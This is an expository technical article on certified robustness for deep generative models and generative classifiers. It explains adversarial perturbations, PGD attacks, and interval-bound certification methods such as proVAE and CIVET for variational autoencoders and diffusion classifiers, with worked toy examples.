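# Certified robustness of deep generative models and generative classifiers

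## What a robustness certificate for a generative model promises

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples how a kind of data arises. If trained on photographs, it can estimate how likely a given photograph is and produce new ones. A generative classifier uses such a model to assign labels. For each class $y$ (cat, dog, truck), it estimates $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input $x$ if $x$ belonged to that class, and it outputs the most probable class. Most image classifiers are instead discriminative, which means they learn to predict the label directly from the pixels.

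Small changes to the input can ruin the output of a deep generative model or a generative classifier, and certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to rule this out by proof. A certificate proves that, for one trained model and one input, a stated property holds for every altered version of that input in a given set. Researchers had working methods for ordinary classifiers by 2018. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, extended the idea to generative models and described their method as the first to do so. Work in this area often uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

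### Perturbations, and attacks that search for them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, chosen to make a model go wrong. Proving anything about such changes requires first defining which ones count. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did this by attaching a set of allowed perturbations to each input, and later work has kept this convention.

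The set is usually a ball. An l-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An l2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker can concentrate this change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

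Radii from the two kinds of ball are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and shifting each of them by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports certificates at l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, all less than half that length.

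Attacking a model within such a ball is an optimisation problem. Write $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker wants the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that makes $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ as large as possible. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises it. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

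$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any result outside the perturbation set to the nearest point in the set. For an l-infinity ball, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. To attack a generative model, the attacker runs the same loop on the log-likelihood, taking steps that lower it to make a real image look improbable.

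PGD can get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which they took as a sign that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. They conceded that an isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist. This possibility is the reason for certificates, since a failed attack has tested only the points it passed through.

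A certificate instead gives an upper limit on the worst loss anywhere in the ball. In *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) point out that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even for networks with the simplest common activation and an l-infinity ball, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time as networks grow. Practical methods therefore use a somewhat pessimistic limit that is fast to compute. They may track an interval for every unit of the network, use a Lipschitz constant (the most the output can change per unit of change in the input), or take a vote over noisy copies of the image (randomized smoothing).

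### How a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model score an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, the latent variable; Condessa and Kolter used 50 numbers per image. The distribution is normally Gaussian, so the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number. The decoder takes one $z$ drawn from that distribution and returns an image $g(z)$, the reconstruction. The decoder alone can also generate a new image from a $z$ drawn from a fixed standard Gaussian $p(z)$, called the prior.

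The likelihood of $x$ under this model is an average over every $z$ that might have produced it, an integral that is intractable for networks of useful size. What one can compute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation measures reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance $\sigma_0^2$, the quantity inside it equals $-\|x-g(z)\|_2^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$ plus a constant, so a poor reconstruction gives a low value. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image is from the prior, and it is zero when the two coincide. A perturbation can worsen both terms. It shifts the encoder's mean and standard deviation, which may increase the KL divergence, and it may lead to a $z$ that suits a different image, so that the reconstruction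 no longer matches the input.

Diffusion models get to a similar bound by a different road. In training one takes a clean image $x_0$, adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at strength $\sigma_t$ to obtain $x_t=x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$, and has a network $h(x_t,\sigma_t)$ estimate the clean image. The noise levels run from almost nothing up to so much that the picture disappears. Generation starts from pure noise and works down through the levels. The denoising error also limits the likelihood from below:

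$$\log p(x_0)\;\ge\;-\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[w_t\,\|h(x_t,\sigma_t)-x_0\|_2^2\big]+C$$

with fixed weights $w_t$ and a constant $C$. An image scores well if the network can recover it at every noise level. If the network also receives a label $y$, the same sum bounds $\log p(x_0\mid y)$.

Bayes' rule turns these scores into a classifier:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c}p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}$$

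When all classes are equally common, the factors $p(y)$ cancel and only the likelihoods matter. Neither VAEs nor diffusion models give the exact likelihood, so the classifier uses each class's ELBO instead. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one per digit, and compared their ELBOs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used a diffusion classifier, which evaluates one diffusion model under each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels.

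Each ELBO is lower than the log-likelihood it replaces by some gap. If the gap is larger for the right class than for a wrong one, the classifier can choose the wrong class even when the true likelihoods would have given the right one. The 2023 derivation assumes that the gap vanishes for every class, which no trained model achieves. A proof about the predicted label doesn't need that assumption, because it concerns the ELBOs that the program actually compares.

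### Why researchers expected generative classifiers to resist attack

A discriminative classifier learns the boundary between classes, and its training does not control how it handles inputs unlike those it was trained on. A generative classifier has to model the whole image. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) bases the hope that generative classifiers are more robust on the "off-manifold" conjecture, which holds that the real images of a class lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible images and that adversarial examples lie far from it. If so, a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered to pass for a dog should still have a low likelihood as a dog. Either the attack fails, or the system can detect the low likelihood and reject the input.

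Their experiments on MNIST and on a two-class task, distinguishing CIFAR-10's aeroplanes from its frogs, supported the idea. They used only two classes because their purely generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly on the full CIFAR-10 problem. Diffusion models later made generative classifiers accurate enough to test on all of CIFAR-10. In 2023 Chen and colleagues reported 75.67% accuracy on it under l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255, which was 4.77 points above the best model then available from adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacked examples. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness among the merits of diffusion classifiers, but notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, rely on adversarial training.

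Condessa and Kolter suspected that defences built on generative models kept disappointing because the generative model is itself a neural network that an attacker can target directly. In their experiments on MNIST, a PGD attack with an l-infinity radius of 0.1 lowered the ELBO of an ordinary VAE from −28.28 to −113.97. A detector that rejects inputs with a low ELBO would therefore reject a valid digit. Schott and colleagues had already treated the encoder as a weak point. At test time they replaced it with a search of the latent space for the best $z$, trying 8,000 random points and then refining the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

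I think any single cause is only part of the explanation here, because some of these defences pair the generative model with a conventional classifier.

In adversarial purification, a diffusion model cleans the input and a conventional discriminative classifier then labels the result. When Chen and colleagues attacked such systems, the cleaned images still showed the right class, but traces of the perturbation remained and the classifier mislabeled the images.

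*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which a better generative model does not fix all this. The case has two classes in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, between radius 1 and radius $1+\Delta$, and the small remainder lies inside the unit ball. Class 1 lies mostly much further out, with a far smaller remainder inside the unit ball, so class 0 is the right answer there. The model is exact about class 1 but treats class 0 as spread evenly over the whole ball of radius $1+\Delta$. This is almost correct in high dimensions, since nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. But the model then places only a fraction $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$ of class 0 inside the unit ball, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If that is less than the fraction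 of class 1 there, the model labels the inside of the unit ball as class 1.

An attacker can then move a class 0 point inward from the shell by at most $\Delta$, which flips the label and raises the likelihood, so no detector flags the change. This works on about half of all inputs, even when the model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution. A good fit to the data therefore cannot replace a certificate. The proof has to start from the particular network and its weights.

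### Three properties a certificate can guarantee

**The likelihood stays above a floor.** This is what Condessa and Kolter prove. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the ELBO, they compute a number $\underline{\mathcal{L}}(x)$ such that

$$\underline{\mathcal{L}}(x)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\;\le\;\log p(x+\delta)\qquad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

If the certified lower bound is −60, no change within the ball can push the log-likelihood below −60. The ELBO is convenient here because any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound may still be too low to be useful.

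**The reconstruction stays within a set distance, with a stated probability.** A VAE's reconstruction almost always changes slightly when its input does, so guaranteeing no change would be impractical. It also varies from run to run on the same input, because the model samples $z$ at random. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that, for every perturbation up to a given l2 length, the reconstructions of the clean and perturbed images lie within l2 distance $r$ of each other with probability above a chosen level. Xu and colleagues use a related definition for l-infinity balls, requiring that, for each input in the ball, a chosen measure of output error stay below a threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$ (their $\delta$ is a probability, unrelated to the perturbation above).

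The probability in these definitions refers to the model's own random draw, and it applies to each perturbed input separately. If the certified probability is 95%, an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly may get a bad reconstruction up to one time in twenty, and the certificate still holds.

One kind of certificate gives a radius around the input within which the predicted class does not change. In 2018, Schott and colleagues derived l2 radii for individual MNIST images, assuming that their search of the latent space finds the true optimum. They thought the search generally came very close, but that is an empirical finding, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the search. Chen and colleagues proved l2 radii for diffusion classifiers in 2024.

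None of these properties implies the others. Suppose a cat picture's log-likelihood as a cat provably cannot fall below −50. If a perturbation can raise its log-likelihood as a dog to −45, the label may still flip. The label can also stay the same while every class likelihood falls sharply, which would matter to anyone using the likelihoods to reject unusual inputs.

### Lowering the likelihood of real inputs and raising that of foreign ones

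An attacker can try to lower or raise the likelihood that a model assigns to an input. In what Condessa and Kolter call an out-of-distribution attack, the attacker perturbs a genuine digit $x$ so that the model assigns it a low likelihood, solving $\min_\delta \log p(x+\delta)$. In what they call an into-distribution attack, the attacker starts from an input $x$ that is not a digit, such as noise or a photograph of a shoe, and perturbs it so that the model assigns it a high likelihood, solving $\max_\delta \log p(x+\delta)$.

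The 2020 certificate puts a lower bound on the likelihood of a genuine input after a small perturbation. It does not limit how much a perturbation can raise the likelihood of an input from outside the data distribution. Condessa and Kolter left that case to future work, explaining that training against it would require some description of everything outside the distribution, which is hard to come by. If a system accepts inputs above a likelihood threshold, a high enough bound guarantees that a small perturbation will not get a genuine digit rejected, but it does not guarantee that the system will reject a foreign input.

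The direction the certificate does not cover is a real weakness, at least in the models of that period. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes and measured the likelihood along the path between them. On MNIST it dropped as it should, and the whole path stayed above their detection threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10 every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of real test images. The blends were, on average, slightly more likely than the photographs they came from. These models were normalizing flows, whose likelihood can be computed exactly, so a loose ELBO cannot explain the result. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) similarly concluded that a robust generative classifier must assign low likelihoods to foreign inputs even after an attacker has modified them, and that existing density models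 did not do this.

### Certified, true and empirical robustness

For the predicted class, three numbers describe how a model fares at a given radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows the label to be stable. True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set; for networks of practical size nobody can compute it. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after the attacks that someone tried. They always come in the same order:

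$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

If a sound proof covers an input, no point in the ball changes its label, so the input counts as truly robust. Every attack on a truly robust input fails, so the input also counts as a survivor.

If an attack succeeds on two of ten test images, empirical robust accuracy is 80%. If a proof method certifies six of the other eight, certified accuracy is 60%. The last two images are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them. A better attack might break them, or a tighter bound might certify them, so true robust accuracy could be 60%, 70% or 80%.

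Empirical tests can greatly overestimate robustness, as the history of purification defences shows. DiffPure, one such defence, had a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255 until Chen and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients and a better step size, which lowered the figure to 44.53%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a further evaluation that controlled the randomness in diffusion-based defences and measured 16.8%. The diffusion classifier's 75.67% is also an empirical figure, so it is only an upper limit on the true robustness. Its creators used strong attacks and checked that their gradients had little variance, which makes a similar drop less likely.

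Certified figures err by underestimating robustness. Chen and colleagues' simplest proof for diffusion classifiers, published in 2024, gives an average l2 radius of 0.156 and cannot give more than 0.39 for any image. They note that this is far below the robustness that attacks had suggested. Some of the shortfall may be real fragility that the attacks missed, and some arises because the proof assumes that the output changes at its maximum rate along the whole perturbation.

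The ordering holds only when all three numbers refer to the same model, test images and perturbation set. The largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 image has radius $0.5/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.009$, a little over 2/255. A certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 therefore does not give a lower bound on accuracy under l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255.

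## Bounding a variational autoencoder with intervals

Certifying a VAE means bounding the worst result that any image in a perturbation set can produce after passing through an encoder, a random draw and a decoder. Interval bound propagation does this by computing a lower and an upper limit on the value of each unit in the network. The technique comes from work on classifiers, where Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used it to reach the best provable accuracy of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Condessa and Kolter applied it to VAEs in a method called proVAE, and Xu and colleagues later used it in a different method, CIVET (Certified Interval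 Variational Autoencoder Training).

A toy VAE with a single pixel shows the arithmetic. The pixel is $x=0.4$ and the l-infinity radius is $\epsilon=0.1$. The encoder returns a Gaussian with mean $2x$ and standard deviation 0.1, and the decoder returns $z/2$, so the model copies its input apart from the noise.

### Pushing a box through a network

An l-infinity ball is already a box: pixel $i$ ranges over $[x_i-\epsilon,\,x_i+\epsilon]$. The first layer forms weighted sums of the pixels. To make such a sum as large as possible, take the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. If $W_+$ holds the positive weights of a layer and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, then an input $v$ between $\underline{v}$ and $\overline{v}$ gives

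$$\overline{Wv}=W_+\overline{v}+W_-\underline{v},\qquad \underline{Wv}=W_+\underline{v}+W_-\overline{v}$$

For example, if $a$ lies in $[0,1]$ and $b$ in $[0.5,0.7]$, then $2a-3b$ is at most $2-1.5=0.5$ and at least $0-2.1=-2.1$. Convolutions are linear, so they follow the same rule, and a bias term shifts both limits. One can also track the centre $m$ and half-width $r$ of each interval, which become $Wm+b$ and $|W|r$, where $b$ is now the bias. Because of the absolute value, widths add and never cancel.

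Activation functions are easier to bound. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, never decrease as their input grows, so applying the function to each limit gives the new limits.

For a classifier, this is almost all that certification requires. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the last step, which is to compute a lower bound on the true class's score minus each other class's score. If every bound is positive, no input in the box changes the label. These score differences are linear in the network's last layer, but the ELBO is nonlinear because it contains squares, logarithms and an average over random draws, and Condessa and Kolter had to bound each one.

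### Bounding the encoder and the KL divergence

The encoder is an ordinary network, so the layer rules give limits $\underline{\mu}_j,\overline{\mu}_j$ on each latent mean and $\underline{\sigma}_j,\overline{\sigma}_j$ on each standard deviation. In practice the encoder outputs $\log\sigma_j$, and exponentiating the limits on $\log\sigma_j$ gives the limits on $\sigma_j$.

The intervals have to pass through every layer, as the text of the proVAE paper describes. The paper's notation could be misread as running the encoder only on the darkest and brightest images in the box and taking the smaller and larger outputs as bounds, which would be unsound. For example, suppose a latent mean equals the first pixel minus the second, and each pixel lies in $[0.3,0.5]$. The darkest and brightest images both give 0, but setting the first pixel to 0.5 and the second to 0.3 gives 0.2.

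For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\big)$$

The ELBO subtracts this quantity, so a lower bound on the ELBO needs an upper bound on it. The term $\mu_j^2$ is largest at whichever end of the interval is further from zero. The term $\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2$ falls until $\sigma_j=1$ and rises afterwards, so its maximum is also at one end. Checking two values for each term is therefore enough:

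$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\sum_j\Big(\max\{\underline{\mu}_j^2,\overline{\mu}_j^2\}+\max\{\underline{\sigma}_j^2-\log\underline{\sigma}_j^2,\;\overline{\sigma}_j^2-\log\overline{\sigma}_j^2\}-1\Big)$$

Maximising a convex function is hard in general, but Condessa and Kolter's method relies on this one splitting into functions of one variable, each over its own interval.

In the toy model the input lies in $[0.3,0.5]$, so the mean lies in $[0.6,1.0]$ and the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The KL divergence is 2.13 for the clean pixel and at most 2.31 over the whole input interval.

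### From the latent draw to a lower bound on the ELBO

To sample the latent variable, VAEs normally draw standard Gaussian noise $\xi$ and set $z=\mu+\sigma\xi$. This reparameterization trick keeps the randomness outside the network, so that training can pass gradients through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It also suits intervals, because for a fixed $\xi$ the formula is linear. With $\xi_+=\max(\xi,0)$ and $\xi_-=\min(\xi,0)$, the limits are

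$$\overline{z}=\overline{\mu}+\overline{\sigma}\,\xi_++\underline{\sigma}\,\xi_-,\qquad \underline{z}=\underline{\mu}+\underline{\sigma}\,\xi_++\overline{\sigma}\,\xi_-$$

For a given mean, $z$ is largest when the standard deviation is as large as possible if the draw is positive, and as small as possible if the draw is negative.

The layer rules then carry this latent box through the decoder and give limits $\underline{g}_i,\overline{g}_i$ on each pixel of the reconstruction. What remains is the squared error. The likelihood of a perturbed image depends on how well the model reconstructs that perturbed image, so both sides of the comparison vary. Pixel $i$ of the input ranges over $[x_i-\epsilon,x_i+\epsilon]$ and its reconstruction over $[\underline{g}_i,\overline{g}_i]$. The largest squared difference is

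$$e_i(\xi)=\max\big\{(x_i+\epsilon-\underline{g}_i)^2,\;(x_i-\epsilon-\overline{g}_i)^2\big\}$$

In the toy model, the latent interval is $[0.6+0.1\xi,\;1.0+0.1\xi]$ and the reconstruction lies in $[0.3+0.05\xi,\;0.5+0.05\xi]$. The input lies in $[0.3,0.5]$, so it can differ from the reconstruction by up to $0.2+0.05|\xi|$.

Putting the pieces together gives the certified lower bound, where $\sigma_0$ is the decoder's fixed standard deviation and $C$ a constant:

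$$\underline{\mathcal{L}}(x)=-\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}-\frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_i e_i(\xi)\Big]+C$$

The corresponding formula in Condessa and Kolter's paper adds a minimum of squared errors instead of subtracting the maximum. This looks like a slip, since their text requires a lower bound on the reconstruction term.

This is a floor on the log-likelihood as well as on the ELBO, because for any image $x'$ in the box

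$$\log p(x')=\mathcal{L}(x')+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x')\,\|\,p(z\mid x')\big)$$

The last term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true distribution of $z$ given $x'$. KL divergence is never negative, so the lower bound holds no matter how poor the encoder is for perturbed images. Training can ignore the constant $C$, but interpreting the result as a log-likelihood requires including it.

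All these operations have gradients, so the bound can serve as the training objective. For each training image, the proVAE algorithm forms the input box, propagates it through the encoder, draws one $\xi$, propagates the latent box through the decoder, computes $\underline{\mathcal{L}}$ and adjusts both networks to raise it. With $\epsilon=0$ this is ordinary VAE training. A model that Condessa and Kolter trained on MNIST at radius 0.1 had an average certified bound of −54.49 on the test images, against an ELBO of −43.41 without perturbation. On CIFAR-10 the same two figures were −296.52 and −138.55, a much wider gap. Each gap reflects both the damage a perturbation could do and the looseness of the interval bounds.

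### What sampling the noise does to the guarantee

The formula for $\underline{\mathcal{L}}$ averages over all possible draws of $\xi$. This average is a valid but pessimistic bound because it allows for an attacker who picks the worst perturbation after seeing each draw, whereas a real attacker must choose before the draw.

No one can compute the average exactly for a real decoder, so the algorithm replaces it with a single draw. The result is a correct bound for that draw only. Over many draws it averages to $\underline{\mathcal{L}}$, but any one value may be higher. In the toy model, the average of $(0.2+0.05|\xi|)^2$ is about 0.058. Roughly 60% of single draws give a smaller error than that, and therefore a lower bound that is too high. The slack in the intervals may offset the difference, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

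This does no harm in training, where the errors average out over many images and steps, and it matters little for a mean over the whole test set. It matters more for a certificate on a single image, a problem the proVAE paper doesn't discuss. One remedy is to take many draws and subtract a statistical margin. The sigmoid at the end of the decoder keeps reconstructed pixels between 0 and 1, so the squared error on an MNIST image at radius 0.1 cannot exceed $784\times1.1^2\approx949$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expectation, then gives a margin of about 18 on the squared error for 10,000 draws and 99.9% confidence. The guarantee would then hold with 99.9% confidence over the sampling rather than with certainty.

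### CIVET bounds an error threshold instead of an average

Xu and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by certifying a limit on the output error that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $M$ be the error measure, such as the mean squared error against a fixed target image. For a random reconstruction $Y$, the error threshold is the smallest such limit:

$$T(Y)=\min\{t:\;P(M(Y)\le t)\ge 1-\delta\}$$

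Each input in the box has its own distribution over reconstructions, and so its own threshold. CIVET finds an upper bound on the largest threshold.

There are infinitely many such distributions, and a decoder can turn a simple Gaussian into something with no usable formula. The way around this is to work in the latent space, before the decoder. A support set $S$ is a region of the latent space that contains $z$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever input in the box the encoder received. Theorem 1 in the CIVET paper is that, for any support set,

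$$\max_{x'}T(Y_{x'})\;\le\;\max_{z\in S}M(g(z))$$

where $Y_{x'}$ is the random reconstruction of $x'$. The proof is short. Call the right-hand side $t_0$. Every $z$ in $S$ decodes to an image with error at most $t_0$. Every input in the box produces a $z$ in $S$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. So for every input the error is at most $t_0$ with at least that probability.

The theorem removes the randomness from the problem. The decoder is deterministic given $z$, so the right-hand side is a worst case that methods for ordinary networks already handle.

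### Choosing the support set

The whole latent space is a valid support set, but it gives a useless bound. Finding the best support set would take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues use only boxes, which interval propagation can take as input.

Suppose one latent variable has a mean in $[\underline{\mu},\overline{\mu}]$ and a standard deviation of at most $\overline{\sigma}$. Extending the interval for the mean by $\zeta$ on both sides gives $S=[\underline{\mu}-\zeta,\overline{\mu}+\zeta]$. Among the Gaussians the encoder might return, those with the largest standard deviation and a mean at either end of its interval have the most probability outside $S$. This is because a wider Gaussian has more probability outside a fixed interval around its mean, and moving the mean away from the centre of $S$ loses more probability at the nearer edge than it gains at the other. So if $S$ contains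 enough of the probability of the Gaussian with mean $\overline{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\overline{\sigma}$, it also does for all the others.

Theorem 2 turns this into a formula. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The margin is $\zeta=\overline{\sigma}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the smallest $p$ with

$$p-\Phi\Big(-\frac{\overline{\mu}-\underline{\mu}}{\overline{\sigma}}-\Phi^{-1}(p)\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

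The first term is the probability of landing below the upper edge, and the second subtracts the probability of landing below the lower edge. $p_0$ has no closed-form solution, but a binary search finds it quickly. If the search stops early, the algorithm returns the upper end of its current range, which makes the box slightly larger but keeps the bound valid.

In the toy model, the mean lies in $[0.6,1.0]$ and the standard deviation is 0.1. We set $\delta=0.05$. The lower edge of the support set is more than five standard deviations below 1.0, so the second term is negligible and $p_0$ is about 0.95. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)\approx1.645$ and $\zeta\approx0.164$, which makes the support set about $[0.44,1.16]$. The decoder halves it to $[0.22,0.58]$. The clean pixel is 0.4, so the error is at most about 0.18 with 95% probability, whatever the perturbation.

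Without any perturbation, the corresponding threshold would be 0.098. Both edges then matter equally, $p_0$ is 0.975, and the margin is the usual 1.96 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues' example falls in between, with a mean in $[0,1]$ and a standard deviation in $[1,2]$. Its margin is 1.77 times the larger standard deviation, and its support set is $[-3.54,4.54]$.

Real VAEs have many latent numbers, and all of them must fall in their intervals at once. For a given input, the encoder draws them independently, so their probabilities multiply. It is enough for each of $d$ intervals to contain its number with probability $(1-\delta)^{1/d}$. For 95% overall and the 32 latent numbers of Xu and colleagues' MNIST model, that probability is 99.84%. When the interval for the mean is wide, this raises the margin from 1.645 to about 2.95 standard deviations. With the 64 latent numbers of their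 CIFAR-10 model, the margin is only slightly larger, at about 3.16.

### Training on several support sets at once

One could train on the bound for a single $\delta$. Xu and colleagues instead combine several, partly because the required probability may not be known at training time and partly because a very large latent box gives a loose bound. They use $\delta$ values of 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, which give three nested boxes covering 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability. If $\mathcal{L}_\delta$ is the interval bound on the decoder's loss over one of these boxes, the training loss is

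$$0.65\,\mathcal{L}_{0.35}+0.15\,\mathcal{L}_{0.2}+0.15\,\mathcal{L}_{0.05}$$

Each box's weight is the probability that a draw falls inside it but outside the next smaller box. Weighting each box by its total probability would favour the largest, even though its extra volume holds very few draws. Widening an interval around a Gaussian's mean from three to four standard deviations on either side makes it a third longer but raises its coverage only from 99.73% to 99.99%.

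With the absolute error as the loss, the three toy bounds are about 0.119, 0.142 and 0.182, and the weighted sum is 0.126. As in numerical integration, the sum adds up steps drawn above the curve of error thresholds, so it approximates from above the average error over the most likely 95% of draws. The sum is only a training objective. The certificate after training comes from a single chosen $\delta$, which is 0.05 in the experiments.

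Xu and colleagues varied the number and spacing of the $\delta$ values on a wireless task, in which a VAE predicts the properties of a radio channel. More values or wider spacing improved performance on clean inputs, but past a certain point certified performance fell. They suspect that when the smallest box holds too little of the distribution, the training no longer controls enough of what the decoder receives.

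CIVET trains on the ordinary VAE loss for the first 250 batches. Over the next 250, the input radius grows from zero to its full size, and from then on the model trains on the sum of the ordinary and certified losses. Each of the three latent boxes requires its own pass through the decoder, which makes CIVET several times slower to train than an ordinary VAE.

ProVAE bounds the whole ELBO, including the KL term, whereas CIVET bounds only the reconstruction error, not the KL divergence or the likelihood. CIVET accounts for the noise without sampling, but a noise draw can fall outside its guarantee with probability $\delta$.

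Xu and colleagues present CIVET as the first certified training method for VAEs that requires neither a Lipschitz constraint nor a fixed latent variance. They don't cite proVAE, which also requires neither, or compare CIVET with it in their experiments.

### Why intervals are loose

Suppose two units both copy the pixel $x$, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, so its output is always 0. If $x$ is in $[0.3,0.5]$, each copy has the same interval, and the subtraction rule gives $[0.3-0.5,\;0.5-0.3] = [-0.2,\;0.2]$. That would be correct for two separate pixels, as in the earlier example of the latent mean, but interval arithmetic does not track where values come from, so it treats both cases alike. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which uses intervals to bound a model's weights during training, also attributes loose bounds to the assumption that quantities vary independently.

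The excess can grow with depth. For example, suppose a layer takes two numbers and outputs their sum and difference. Applying it twice returns the original numbers, doubled. Each layer doubles the width of the intervals, so two layers quadruple it although the true range has only doubled. After ten such layers, the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true range.

ProVAE has this problem at its last step, because the image enters the squared error twice, as the target and through the reconstruction. The toy VAE reconstructs any $x'$ as $x'+0.05\xi$, so the true error is $0.05|\xi|$ for every input in the box, but the certified error is $0.2+0.05|\xi|$. Averaged over the noise, the certified squared error is about 0.058, about 23 times the true value of 0.0025. A VAE that copied every MNIST image perfectly would have a true squared error of zero, but its certified squared error at radius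 0.1 would be at least $784\times0.2^2\approx31$.

CIVET's bound of 0.18 for the toy model is tight. At $x'=0.5$, the reconstruction is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, and its distance from 0.4 exceeds 0.182 in 5% of draws. The intervals add no slack here because the target is fixed and the pixel reaches the output by a single path, so no value enters the calculation twice. In a real encoder, every pixel feeds many units whose outputs later recombine, so CIVET's intervals become loose too.

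A ReLU whose input may be either negative or positive loosens the bounds further. If the input lies in $[-1,1]$, the output lies in $[0,1]$. Keeping only these two intervals allows an input of −1 to be paired with an output of 1, even though the ReLU maps −1 to 0. Linear relaxations exclude such pairs by bounding the output with linear functions of the input. According to *Position* (2025), an assessment of what certificates contribute to security, these relaxations usually give tighter bounds, while interval propagation applies more generally.

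*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) recommends affine arithmetic, which writes every value as a linear function of shared unknowns. The pixel becomes $0.4+0.1e$, with $e$ between −1 and 1. Both copies use the same $e$, so their difference is exactly 0. Xu and colleagues suggest zonotopes, the shapes that such expressions describe, as more precise support sets.

### Why training on loose bounds still works

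Ordinary training does not encourage a network to keep its intervals narrow, so its certificates are poor. Xu and colleagues bounded the mean squared error of an ordinary VAE on MNIST at 0.1426 for radius 0.1, compared with an error of 0.0023 on clean images. Training on attacked images lowered the certified error to 0.0648, and CIVET lowered it to 0.0089. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the certified error was 0.2098 for the ordinary VAE and 0.0153 for CIVET.

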